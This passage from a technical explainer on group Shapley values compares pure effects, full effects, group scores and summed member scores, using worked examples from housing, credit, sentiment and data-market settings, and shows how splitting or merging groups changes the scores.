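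Each score measures something different. Someone who knows nothing about a case should raise the expected output by 2 after learning the values in A, while someone who knows the whole case should lower it by 10 after losing those values. The group Shapley value of 6 is a fair share of the total under Shapley's conditions, which is useful for dividing a payment or a budget, but it does not correspond to any single change in what is known.

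With two groups, the group Shapley value is halfway between the pure effect and the full effect. With three or more, it can lie outside that range. An example is f = 6x₁x₂ − 6x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent with mean 0 and each forms its own group. The pure effect of x₁ is 0, and its full effect is also 0 because 6 and −6 cancel, but its Shapley value is 6/2 − 6/3 = 1. So a feature that acts only through interactions can still have equal pure and full effects at a particular input.

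The three scores agree if all the dividends that span several groups are zero. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for single features: two scores that use the same value function can differ only by a weighted sum of the dividends of sets with two or more features. The other source of disagreement they identify is the removal method, which changes the value function.

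### Where existing methods fall

Fumagalli and colleagues use this scheme to classify many methods. The table shows some that apply to groups, along with methods that retrain the model.

| What v measures | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Partial dependence, ArchAttribute | SHAP | Occlusion, PredDiff |
| Variance of the output | Closed Sobol' index | Shapley value of the variance | Total Sobol' index |
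| Performance of a fixed model | Group-only permutation importance | SAGE, grouped Shapley importance | Grouped permutation importance |
| Performance after retraining | Leave-one-group-in | Grouped Shapley importance | Leave-one-group-out |

Partial dependence minus the average output belongs in the pure column. ArchAttribute starts from a baseline input and inserts the group's actual values. Occlusion does the reverse, starting from the actual input and covering part of it, such as a patch of an image. PredDiff also measures the loss from removing a group, but it averages over plausible replacements instead of using a fixed baseline. An occlusion map and a partial dependence plot can therefore give different impressions of the same model without either being wrong.

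The full effect can be used to remove bias from a model. Some features, such as gender and ethnicity, should not influence a decision, and Hiabu and colleagues delete every component that involves them. This is the same as subtracting the full effect of these protected features. Subtracting only their pure effect would leave their interactions with other features in the model, such as any interaction between gender and income.

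Some gradient-based methods don't fit exactly into any column. A simple one multiplies the slope of the output along a feature by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the running example, with a baseline of 0, this gives 9 for x₁, which is also its full effect. But Fumagalli and colleagues show that the method counts an interaction more than once if the feature appears in it with a power above 1. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), it gives x₁ a score of 2, although the whole output is 1. Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight path from the baseline, divide the same output in proportion to the powers, so x₁ gets ⅔ and x₂ gets ⅓. The Shapley value gives each ½.

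The amount of computation may also influence the choice. A pure or full effect requires only two values of v, while an exact group Shapley value for k groups requires all 2ᵏ.

### Scores based on prediction errors

Au and colleagues define five importance scores for groups, each of which measures changes in a model's average error. Two of them keep the model fixed and remove features by permutation, which means shuffling their values across the rows of the data:

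- Grouped permutation importance is the increase in error after shuffling the group. All its columns move together, so the dependence within the group survives.
- Group-only permutation importance compares the error after shuffling all the features with the error after shuffling all except the group.

Two others train new models:

- Leave-one-group-out importance is the increase in error when the model has to do without the group from the start.
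- Leave-one-group-in importance is the reduction in error from training on the group alone, compared with always predicting the mean (or the most common class).

The fifth, grouped Shapley importance, takes one of the two "alone" measures as its value function and uses the groups as players.

A large grouped permutation importance means that the existing model relies on the group, but a model retrained without the group might do just as well, so one may not need to keep collecting its data. Only leave-one-group-out importance measures how much performance drops when the model is retrained without the group. Au and colleagues recommend leave-one-group-in importance when data are expensive, for instance when a clinic can afford only one of several measuring devices.

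The difference can be large in practice. In one of the paper's data sets, the task is to predict the heat value of 129 fossil fuel samples from humidity and two groups of spectral measurements, one near-infrared and one ultraviolet-visible. Training a random forest on the ultraviolet-visible group alone reduced the mean squared error by 15.74, but leaving this group out of the full set of features also reduced the error, by 2.14. The group is informative by itself, but a forest that already has the near-infrared data predicts slightly better without it. With so few samples, the small improvement could be due to chance.

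When there are many groups, a group's measured effect can depend heavily on its position in the order in which they enter. *FORTE* (2026), a framework for deciding which features to drop from a recommender system, measured the effects of 189 feature groups in 20 orders. The effect stayed positive in every order for fewer than a third of the groups. The effects within one order always add up to the effect of the whole set, so the total was measured far more precisely than the effect of a typical group. *FORTE* therefore uses individual scores only to screen candidates and then tests the chosen set as a whole before retraining.

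### Two groups that are nearly copies

A gap between a group's pure and full effects can have a cause other than interaction, as it does in a simulation by Au and colleagues. They generated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features each. The features in G₁ were noisy copies of a hidden variable U, those in G₂ were copies of the features in G₁ with a little more noise, and those in G₃ were noisy copies of an independent variable V. The target was 2U + V plus a small error, so it contained no interaction. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible black-box model.

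The last two columns of the table show the values expected from a simple additive model, assuming that the copies are perfect and that the model takes half of the 2U from G₁ and half from G₂.

| Score | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | Expected for G₁ and G₂ | Expected for G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-only permutation | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 | 6 | 2 |
| Grouped Shapley | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 | 4 | 2 |
| Grouped permutation | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
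| Leave-one-group-in | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-group-out | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

The additive model comes close to most of the results. Its squared error is zero with all features intact and 10 after shuffling everything. If only G₁ is intact, the model gets half of the 2U right and the error is 4, so the group-only importance of G₁ is 10 − 4 = 6. Shuffling only G₁ spoils half of the 2U and gives an error of 2. G₁ and G₂ together have a value of 8, which is 4 less than the sum of their separate values, so their dividend is −4. This negative dividend comes entirely from redundancy, since the additive model has no interactions.

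The calculation also explains why G₃ has higher permutation scores than retraining scores, even though it is independent of the other groups. A shuffled group feeds the model a wrong value, and the error then includes the variation of both the wrong value and the right one. A retrained model simply predicts the average for the missing part, which costs half as much. One should therefore not compare a permutation score with a retraining score as though they were on the same scale. (The leave-one-group-in score of 0.58 for G₃ is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 1.01 across the ten test sets.)

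The retraining scores show the redundancy of G₁ and G₂ most clearly, because either group is useful alone but adds little when the other is present. Au and colleagues confirmed this with a procedure that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the group that reduces the error most. In 100 repetitions on different subsamples, it chose G₁ first 46 times and G₂ first 54 times, and it always added G₃ next, which reduced the mean squared error from about 1.2 to 0.2. The remaining copy, G₁ or G₂, reduced the error by more than the threshold of 0.001 in only 15 repetitions.

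In this simulation the pure effects are larger than the full effects, whereas in the running example they are smaller. The direction of the difference is not enough to tell redundancy from interaction, because an interaction can have a negative dividend, as in the example with the two maximum functions, and dependence can make features more useful together, as with homework and the review session.

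A gap between the pure and full effects is more conclusive if v is a single prediction and the removal method is baseline or marginal. Any gap then proves that the model is not groupwise additive, because in a groupwise additive model, adding a group would change the prediction by the same amount whatever else is known, even if the groups are exact copies of each other.

### Redundant or switched off

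Even when the gap is due to an interaction, its size does not show what kind of interaction it is. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, contrasts the logical functions OR and AND. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each equals 1 half of the time. The case to explain is (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) for OR and (1, 0) for AND.

| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
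| Average output | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pure effect of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full effect of x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Pure effect of x₂ | 0.25 | −0.25 |

All the scores of x₁ are the same in the OR and AND cases, and so is the dividend of the pair, −0.25. In the OR case, x₁ has no full effect because x₂ is enough on its own, while in the AND case, x₂ blocks it. Only the effect of x₂ distinguishes the two cases.

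Oh labels features by comparing their full and pure effects. A feature is "amplified" if its full effect is larger than its pure effect and has the same sign, and "reversed" if the signs differ. If the full effect is smaller, the feature is "redundant" when the remaining features alone make up for at least half of the difference, and "gated" otherwise. Other labels cover features that have no relevant effect or the same effect in both settings. The definitions also apply to groups, and group A in the running example would count as amplified.

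On eight real data sets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. Oh does not claim that the method detects interactions better than existing ones, and in tests on trained models it was slightly worse at finding the interacting pairs. The labels also depend on the threshold the user chooses for what counts as a relevant effect.

### House prices and a film review

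Fumagalli and colleagues compared pure and full effects on the California housing data. They trained a tree ensemble and used the variance of its output under marginal removal as the value function. Latitude and longitude had large pure effects, and their dividend was negative. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mostly because of interactions that involved the two coordinates. An analyst who looked only at pure effects would have missed how heavily the model relied on income.

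For a neural network trained on the same data, they used predictive performance as the value function, again with marginal removal. This time the pure effects of latitude and longitude were negative, which means that the network predicted worse with one coordinate than with none, and the dividend of the pair was strongly positive. The two experiments used different models, so the value function need not be the only reason for the change of sign. It can be a sufficient reason, however. Consider the additive model f = x₁ + x₂ for two features with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. (California's coordinates are also negatively correlated in this way, since the state runs from the north-west to the south-east.)

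| What v measures | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Reduction in squared error | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The two features nearly cancel, so the output hardly varies when both are known. When only one is known, the prediction varies a lot, and most of this variation is wrong. The features therefore appear redundant by one measure and synergistic by the other, even though the model contains no interaction. The trained models may well contain a real interaction, since König and colleagues found a large one between location features after separating out dependence, but the sign of the dividend alone doesn't establish it.

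Fumagalli and colleagues also explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model, a version of DistilBERT trained on film reviews, gives scores from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They removed words by replacing them with a mask token. The full sentence scored 0.81 and the fully masked one scored 0.54, so the difference to explain was 0.28.

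Alone, "enjoyable" had a positive effect, while "bad", "but" and "acting" had negative ones. The Shapley value of "but" was nevertheless positive, because the word interacted strongly and positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", and its share of these interactions outweighed its negative pure effect. This makes sense, since "but" after a criticism usually introduces something better, and it has nothing to reverse without the other words. The full effects of the words were mostly positive.

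The starting point of 0.54 affects all of these numbers. The model rates a sentence with no visible words as fairly positive, so a negative score for a word means only that it makes the rating less positive than that.

If each clause of the sentence is a group, all three scores for the second clause include the full dividend of "but" and "enjoyable", since both words are in that clause. The words "bad" and "but" are in different clauses, so the second clause's pure effect excludes their dividend, its group Shapley value includes half of it, and its full effect includes all of it.

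## Why a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores

In the running example, group A = {x₁, x₂} has a group Shapley value of 6, but its members' Shapley values add up to 7. The dividends show which interactions between the groups cause this gap.

### Groups as players or features as players

The group Shapley value is the result of applying Shapley's formula with each group as a single player. The post-grouped Shapley value is the sum of the Shapley values of the group's individual features.

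*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces the group Shapley value to a 1989 paper by the economist Faruk Gul. The group Shapley value is the only rule that meets Shapley's conditions when the groups are the players. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer post-grouped values, which are sums of the members' Shapley values, because these are not in general Shapley values of the groups and take longer to compute.

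The members' scores meet the same conditions with the features as players, so uniqueness doesn't determine which scores to use. The two sets of conditions can conflict. Suppose the model is 6x₁x₂x₃ and the case is again (1, 1, 1). The three features are interchangeable, so each should get 2, which gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 2. But the two groups are also interchangeable, since neither has any effect without the other, so each should get 3. No scores that add up to 6 can treat the features equally, treat the groups equally, and make A's score the sum of its members' scores.

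### The remainder formula

The remainder R(A) is the group Shapley value of A minus its post-grouped Shapley value. To calculate it, we start with one set S of features with dividend δ(S), and we say that S touches a group if S contains at least one of the group's features.

With features as players, the members of S share the dividend equally, so the members of A together get a fraction |S ∩ A| / |S| of it. With groups as players, the k groups that S touches share it equally, so A gets 1/k. Subtracting one share from the other and adding up over all the dividends gives

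R(A) = Σ δ(S) · (1/k − |S ∩ A| / |S|), summed over all the sets S that touch A.

The number k depends on S. For two groups, A and B, some typical shares are:

| Features in S | A's share as a group | A's share as a sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 from A, 1 from B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 from A, 1 from B | 50% | 67% | −17 points |
| 2 from A, 2 from B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
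| 99 from A, 1 from B | 50% | 99% | −49 points |

Effects inside one group never contribute to the difference between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores, and neither do two-feature effects between groups. A larger effect can contribute only if the groups it touches supply unequal numbers of features, and even then it may make no difference for some of those groups. If three groups supply one, two and three features, the group calculation gives each a third of the dividend. Summing the members' scores gives them a sixth, a third and a half respectively, so the result is the same for the group with two features.

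In the running example, the only uneven effect is 6x₁x₂x₃, which gives R(A) = 6 × (½ − ⅔) = −1 and R(B) = 6 × (½ − ⅓) = 1. The groups' remainders always sum to zero because both kinds of score add up to the same total. The term 2x₁x₃ is also a between-group interaction, but it adds nothing to either remainder, whatever its coefficient.

A remainder can change the conclusions that an analyst draws from the scores. Two small variations on the running example, again at (1, 1, 1), show how:

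| Model | A as a group | A as a sum | B as a group | B as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| −3.5x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, B is the more important group if the groups are the players, but A is more important if the features are the players. In the third row, A lowers the output according to one score and raises it according to the other.

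The gap can be much wider when groups differ greatly in size. Suppose the whole output is one interaction between 99 features in one group and a single feature in another. The larger group gets 50% of the credit if it is scored as a group, and 99% if its members' scores are added up. If the interaction instead involves ten groups, one with 91 features and the others with one each, the large group's share is 10% when scored as a group and 91% when its members' scores are added up.

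### A different score with a similar name

Some papers use similar names for a score that treats one group as a single player and leaves all the other features separate. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, call it the Merge Shapley value. If a set has t features, q of them in the group, the merged group gets 1/(t − q + 1) of that set's dividend, while the members' separate values add up to q/t of it. This is the same rule as before, with each feature outside the group counted as its own group.

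Suppose an interaction involves two features from group A and three from group B. A gets 40% of it if its members' scores are added, 50% if A and B are each merged into one player, and 25% if only A is merged. Anyone comparing published group scores should therefore check whether the features outside the group were merged or kept separate. Jullum and colleagues do not merge only one group, because they want to compare groups with each other and because the computation time would still grow exponentially with the number of separate features.

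Kępczyński and Skibski confirm that merging and summing agree when only pairs of players interact, but they don't find this reassuring. In one of their games, players 1 and 2 together produce one unit of a good, and players 3 and 4 together produce another. Both methods give {1, 2} and {1, 3} a score of 1 each, even though removing players 1 and 3 destroys both units and removing players 1 and 2 destroys only one.

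Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, gives a group one member's share of every dividend that involves the group, however many of its members take part. It scores the pairs at ½ and 1. However, the scores of the groups in a partition need not add up to the total. In the running example, A would get 1 + 1 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 5 and B would get 4, which leaves 2 of the 11 units unassigned. So the union score is better suited to finding the group whose removal does the most damage than to dividing up a prediction.

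### The remainder as a measure of interaction

Au and colleagues derived a similar result for importance scores based on a model's performance. They found that the remainder depends only on higher-order interactions between the group's features and features in other groups. They suggest using the size of the remainder to measure how much of this interaction the model has learned.

Au and colleagues write that at least all two-way interactions between groups cancel. The formula shows that this is true of effects that involve two features, but not of all effects that involve two groups. The term 6x₁x₂x₃ involves only groups A and B, yet it causes the remainder in the running example. In a footnote that also appears in the published version, *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect*, they add that the higher-order terms mostly cancel only in part, depending on the number of features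 in each group. The factor 1/k − |S ∩ A| / |S| gives this dependence exactly.

The remainder has several weaknesses as a measure of interaction. It misses any effect to which the groups contribute equal numbers of features, such as 6x₁x₂x₃x₄ with two features in each group. Uneven effects, to which the groups contribute different numbers of features, can also cancel out. If x₃ and x₄ are both in B, the model 6x₁x₂x₃ − 6x₁x₂x₄ has no remainder when all four features equal 1, although both of its terms are uneven. The size of the remainder also depends on how the features are split between the groups, and the same dividend adds almost three times as much to it when the split is 99 to 1 as when it is 2 to 1. Although a large remainder is evidence of large uneven dividends, a small one is weak evidence that the groups act separately.

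The value function also affects what a remainder means. When Au and colleagues measure performance by shuffling features, a model that sums single-feature terms has no remainder under squared error, no matter how correlated its features are. Expanding the square gives products of terms from at most two features, so no dividend involves three or more features.

When the model is retrained for each set of features, a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores even without any interaction. Suppose that three sensors always agree and that any one of them predicts the target perfectly, so every non-empty set has a value of 1. Each single sensor then has a dividend of 1, each pair −1 and all three together +1. If two of the sensors form a group, the group's score is ½, while its members' individual scores sum to ⅔. The difference of −⅙ is due to redundancy.

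The remainder can also be impractical to compute, because it requires the members' scores. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a later workshop version of their paper, Jullum and colleagues explain a model of bowel disease by scoring 23 sets of genes. The sets contain 4,834 genes, although the model gives a non-zero weight to only 45 of them. Even with the sets as players, they sampled 5,000 combinations instead of evaluating all 8.4 million. An exact calculation with every gene as a player would be infeasible. Remainders are therefore hardest to check for data with many features, where grouping is most useful to analysts.

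With Shapley values, effects inside a group cancel when the sum of the members' scores is subtracted from the group's score, but many other scores lack this property. Au and colleagues simulated two equally important categorical features with four categories each, and coded one of them as three columns of zeros and ones. Shuffling the three columns together gave an importance of 2.65, close to the other feature's 2.63. Shuffling them one at a time gave 2.45, 1.00 and 1.71, which add up to 5.16. For permutation importance, the sum of the members' scores can therefore be far from the group's score even if the group doesn't interact with anything outside it.

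### Columns that belong together

One-hot coding is a strong argument for treating groups as players, because the number of columns is a by-product of the coding. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, study this approach for decision trees. A tree sends each input along a path of yes/no tests to a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose an input reaches some leaf only if it takes x₁, x₂ and x₃ from the case to explain rather than the baseline. With features as players, each of the three gets a third of the leaf's value. With groups A and B as players, each group gets half. Laberge and Pequignot prove that, in general, the shares depend on the number of groups the path tests, not the number of features. Their algorithm for groups is the usual tree algorithm with group labels in place of feature labels.

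A sum of feature scores can also include outputs for impossible inputs. Let x₁ be the column for blood type AB and x₂ the column for type O, and suppose the case has type AB and the baseline has type O. Taking x₁ from the case and x₂ from the baseline creates a patient with both blood types. Suppose the tree has a leaf worth 6 that such patients reach only if x₃ also comes from the case. The feature scores for that leaf are 1 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. The scores of the two blood-type columns add up to −1, but the columns score 0 as a group, because x₁ and x₂ then always switch together and no input in the calculation reaches the leaf.

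Recoding numerical features can cause a similar problem. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a credit model with two features, the counts of payments less than three months overdue and more than three months overdue. A bank could just as well record the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months overdue. Rewriting the model for the new features leaves every prediction unchanged.

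For a client with 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments, the original code leaves one of the two overdue features at its baseline of zero. The other overdue feature and the client's income are each enough to raise the prediction from almost 0 to almost 1, so the overdue features' scores sum to ½. In the new code, both overdue features equal 40, and any of the three features is enough. Each overdue feature now gets ⅓, so their sum rises to ⅔. The group Shapley value is ½ under both codes because it uses only outputs with the whole group present or the whole group absent, and recoding the group doesn't change those outputs.

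In another of their examples, the probability of default is

f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The group A consists of the number of overdue payments, x₁, and the amount owed, x₂, while x₃ is an external credit score. With a baseline of 0 for every feature, the scores are approximately:

| Case | A as a group | A as a sum | B as a group | B as a sum |
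|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

The client in the second row has more overdue payments, but the post-grouped score for overdue debt is lower. Chen, Chen and Ye call this absurd, but there is a reason for it. At (2, 2, 2), the credit score can outweigh either debt feature when the other is absent. At (4, 2, 2), it can no longer outweigh x₁, so it offers less protection and its negative score moves closer to zero. The prediction is close to 1 in both cases, so A's total has to fall by the same amount.

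Still, few clients would accept an explanation that gives missed payments a smaller role when more payments are missed. The group Shapley value rules this out under baseline removal if the model's output never falls when x₁ rises. A higher x₁ can raise the output with A present but has no effect with A absent. The sum lacks this guarantee because x₂'s contribution is often measured against sets that already contain x₁. Chen, Chen and Ye also found such a reversal in a model trained on public credit data. When one payment moved from the 30-day band to the more serious 60-day band, the summed score for overdue payments fell, while the group score did not.

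These examples make a more convincing case for group scores when the features record the same thing in different ways than when each feature contributes separately and the groups are just a convenience. In the 99-to-1 interaction, the single feature gets half the credit only because the analyst put it in a group by itself, and it would get a different share under another partition.

### When the two scores must agree

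Jullum and colleagues prove that the group and post-grouped Shapley values are equal when the model is groupwise additive and the groups are independent of each other. Each feature then has the same Shapley value as it would if only its own group's part of the model were explained. Both scores for the group equal that part's output minus its average. They say these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and are rarely met in practice.

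Their proof uses conditional removal. With marginal or baseline removal, groupwise additivity alone makes the remainder zero, however dependent the groups are. If f = g(x_A) + h(x_B), learning x₃ never changes the average of g, and learning a feature of A never changes the average of h, so all the dividends between the groups are zero.

With conditional removal, x₃ can carry information about x₁ and x₂, so learning x₃ can change the expected value of g. Jullum and colleagues therefore need independence to replace the expected value of g given all the known features with its expected value given only the known features in A.

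A linear model is enough to show what happens without independence. Let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of ½ between each pair. At (1, 1, 1), one known feature implies an expected value of ½ for each of the others, and two known features imply ⅔ for the third:

| Number of features in S | Value v(S) | Dividend δ(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 | 2 |
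| 2 | 1 + 1 + ⅔ = 2.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The dividend for all three features is 1. A receives ½ of it when scored as a group and ⅔ when its members' scores are summed, so its remainder is 1 × (½ − ⅔) = −0.17. A therefore scores 1.83 as a group, compared with a sum of 2, and B scores 1.17 as a group, compared with a sum of 1. With marginal removal, A scores 2 and B scores 1 by either method.

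Dependence between groups doesn't always have this effect. If x₃ were correlated with x₁ but x₂ were independent of both, x₂ would contribute 1 regardless of which other features were known. No dividend would involve all three features, so the two scores would agree.

The conditions therefore play different roles:

| Model and groups | Marginal or baseline removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
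| Groupwise additive, independent groups | No remainder | No remainder |
| Groupwise additive, dependent groups | No remainder | Remainder possible |
| Not groupwise additive | Remainder possible | Remainder possible |

### The simulations of Jullum and colleagues

Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores in simulations that break these conditions. They used ten normally distributed features with variance 1 and the same correlation between every pair, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. One partition had three groups, with four, four and two features, and the other had five groups of two. For each of 100 test cases, they computed both scores with conditional removal and averaged the absolute difference over the groups. They knew the features' true distribution, so the only error in the value function came from estimating each conditional average with 1,000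 random draws.

They compared six models, all rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Three had linear main effects, and any interactions were products of two features. The other three had cosines as main effects, and their interactions had the form ab + ab² + a²b for two features a and b.

| Main effects | Interactions | Gap at zero correlation | Gap at higher correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | Close to zero | Larger |
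| Linear | Inside groups | Close to zero | Larger |
| Linear | Between groups | Close to zero | Larger |
| Cosine | None | Close to zero | Larger |
| Cosine | Inside groups | Close to zero | Larger |
| Cosine | Between groups | Large | No clear further increase |

The first five rows agree with the remainder formula. At zero correlation, the features are independent and each product between groups in the third model involves two features, so these products should leave no remainder. At higher correlations, conditional removal creates dividends for larger sets of features, as in the example with three correlated features.

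In another experiment, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups, using the two models with interactions inside groups. The gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was low. This also fits the theorem, which allows any dependence inside a group.

For the linear models, the gaps were larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more features per group makes the post-grouped values more variable. Unequal group sizes may also contribute. If all ten features were exact copies, conditional removal would give every non-empty set the same value. The three groups would then get a third each when scored as groups, but 40%, 40% and 20% when their members' scores were summed. The five pairs would get 20% each by both methods.

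The large gap in the last row of the table conflicts with the formula. Each interaction in that model involves two features from different groups. For a = b = 1, the expression ab + ab² + a²b equals 3. With independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, each feature has a main effect of 1, which leaves an interaction of 1. The expression therefore adds a main effect plus half the interaction, 1 + ½ = 1.5, to each feature's score, or to its group's score if the features enter as groups. The same reasoning applies to any function of two independent features, so the exact gap at zero correlation is zero.

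Jullum and colleagues attribute the small gaps that remain when both of their conditions hold to the random draws, but they give no reason for the large gap, which did not appear in the model with the same kind of nonlinear interaction inside groups. The workshop version does not explain it either. It presents three real-data examples, refers to the earlier paper for comparisons of the two scores, and mentions that its authors know of no general result for computing feature scores from group scores or the reverse. The remainder formula is not such a result, because it requires the dividends. Without an explanation for the large gap, the simulation is not good evidence that two-feature interactions between groups make the scores disagree.

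### How much interaction a remainder requires

If the features are independent and v is a single prediction, the dividends are the effects from functional ANOVA, which are orthogonal. The variance of A's remainder over all cases is then

Var(R(A)) = Σ (1/k − |S ∩ A| / |S|)² · σ_S², summed over the sets S that touch A.

In the running example, the remainder of A is −x₁x₂x₃, which has a variance of 36/36 = 1, although the between-group interaction has a variance of 40. Uneven effects can cancel at a single input. Because their variances cannot cancel, a remainder of zero at every input rules out uneven effects.

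With two groups, the factor in brackets always lies between −½ and ½, so the variance of the remainder is less than a quarter of the variance of the between-group interaction. The group and post-grouped scores will therefore usually be close if the interaction is weak, but they can be close even when it is strong. In the model f = 1,000x₁x₃, for example, the interaction between A and B accounts for all of the variance, yet the remainder is zero for every input.

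Strong interaction between groups therefore does not always make a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores. Under marginal or baseline removal, the scores for a single prediction differ in this way only if a between-group interaction involves at least three features, with unequal numbers from the groups it touches, and other such interactions do not cancel it. Under conditional removal, or when v measures performance after retraining, dependence between the groups can produce a difference even if the model contains no interactions.

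Other group scores can still differ when the remainder is zero. For f = 1,000x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), group A's score and the sum of its members' scores are both 500, but its pure effect is 0 and its full effect is 1,000.

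## What happens when groups are split or merged

Redrawing the groups can change a group's score even if the model, the case and the group's own features stay the same. Suppose a model's output of 1 comes entirely from a three-way interaction between x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the groups are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Neither group contributes anything without the other, so each has a group Shapley value of ½. If the analyst splits the second group into {x₂} and {x₃}, the three groups are interchangeable and each gets ⅓. The combined score of x₂ and x₃ rises from ½ to ⅔, and the score of x₁ falls from ½ to ⅓.

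### What decides the size and direction of the change

In Shapley's random line-up, a dividend goes to the last of its players to arrive. A group that enters as two players has two chances of being last instead of one. If k groups share the dividend δ(S), each gets 1/k of it. Suppose one of these groups splits and S has members in both halves. There are then k + 1 players, and the halves together get 2/(k + 1). The change in the group's total is therefore

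Σ δ(S) · (k − 1) / (k(k + 1)), summed over all the sets S with members in both halves.

| Groups sharing the dividend before the split | Share before | Share after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

Splitting a group changes group totals only through interactions that involve both parts and at least one other group, and therefore at least three features. Each split shifts at most a sixth of each such interaction's dividend, but the shifts add up over repeated splits. Once every feature is its own group, each original group's total equals the sum of its members' individual scores, and the remainder formula gives the overall change.

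The fraction in the formula is never negative, so the direction of the change depends on the signs of the dividends. In Shapley's glove game, someone with two right gloves gets 50 cents when the only other player has one left glove. If the owner of the right gloves puts them in two separate companies, each company gets about 17 cents, or 33 cents together, because the companies compete for the same partner. The dividend of the three players is −1, so the split costs the owner a sixth of a dollar. Merging has the opposite effect, so two separate owners of right gloves would gain by forming a cartel.

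### Shell companies

Lee and colleagues work out when an owner of training data gains by splitting the data among shell companies. The market pays by group Shapley value, and the value function is the performance of a model trained on the data of the owners who are present. They prove that this shell company attack raises the owner's expected total if

Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0 for every s,

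where Ū(s) is the expected performance after training on s records. On a typical learning curve, each additional record helps less than the one before. The condition says that this decline itself slows down.

For example, let performance with s records be s/(s + 100), and let companies A and B own 100 equally good records each. A adds 0.50 if it arrives first and 0.17 if it arrives second, so its score is the average, 0.33. If B splits into two companies with 50 records each, A can also arrive between them, where it adds 0.27. That is less than the average of the other two contributions, so A's score falls to 0.31.

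| Number of companies B uses | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 43% | 57% |

If A also splits into 100 companies, both owners are back at 50%.

The theorem assumes all records come from the same distribution, so on average only their number matters. It also depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a model needs 150 records to work at all, B's share falls from ½ to ⅓ when it splits in two, because A can reach 150 with either half. So splitting is not always profitable, but an owner who can estimate the learning curve will know when it is.

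Lee and colleagues tested the attack on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. They divided the credit for newly generated logos among the brands, measuring performance by how likely the model was to produce these images. They then split Google's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. For images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite now received larger shares than Vodafone, although the training images had not changed.

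### Who the players are

Jullum and colleagues treat the groups as the players and call the group Shapley value the "proper" one, because it is the only value that meets Shapley's conditions for those players. On this view, a new partition creates a new game, so there is no reason to expect the old scores to carry over, and a change after a split is not an error. *Dimensions of Power* concludes that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable.

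Lee and colleagues also start from Shapley's conditions, but they apply two of them to the records inside the groups and add a fifth condition:

- **Null player:** A group gets nothing if no part of its data ever changes the model's performance.
- **Symmetry:** Two groups of equal size get the same value if their records can be paired so that exchanging any of the pairs never changes the performance.
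- **Linearity:** If the performance measure is a weighted sum of two measures, so is each group's value.
- **Efficiency:** The groups' values add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data.
- **Faithfulness:** A group that appears in two partitions has the same value in both.

They prove that only the sum of the individual Shapley values satisfies all five conditions. The three-way interaction illustrates the proof. When every feature is its own group, the first four conditions are Shapley's own, so each feature gets ⅓. In the partition {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, faithfulness requires x₁ to keep its ⅓, and efficiency then leaves ⅔ for the other group. In a larger game, faithfulness extends this result to every partition that contains the group.

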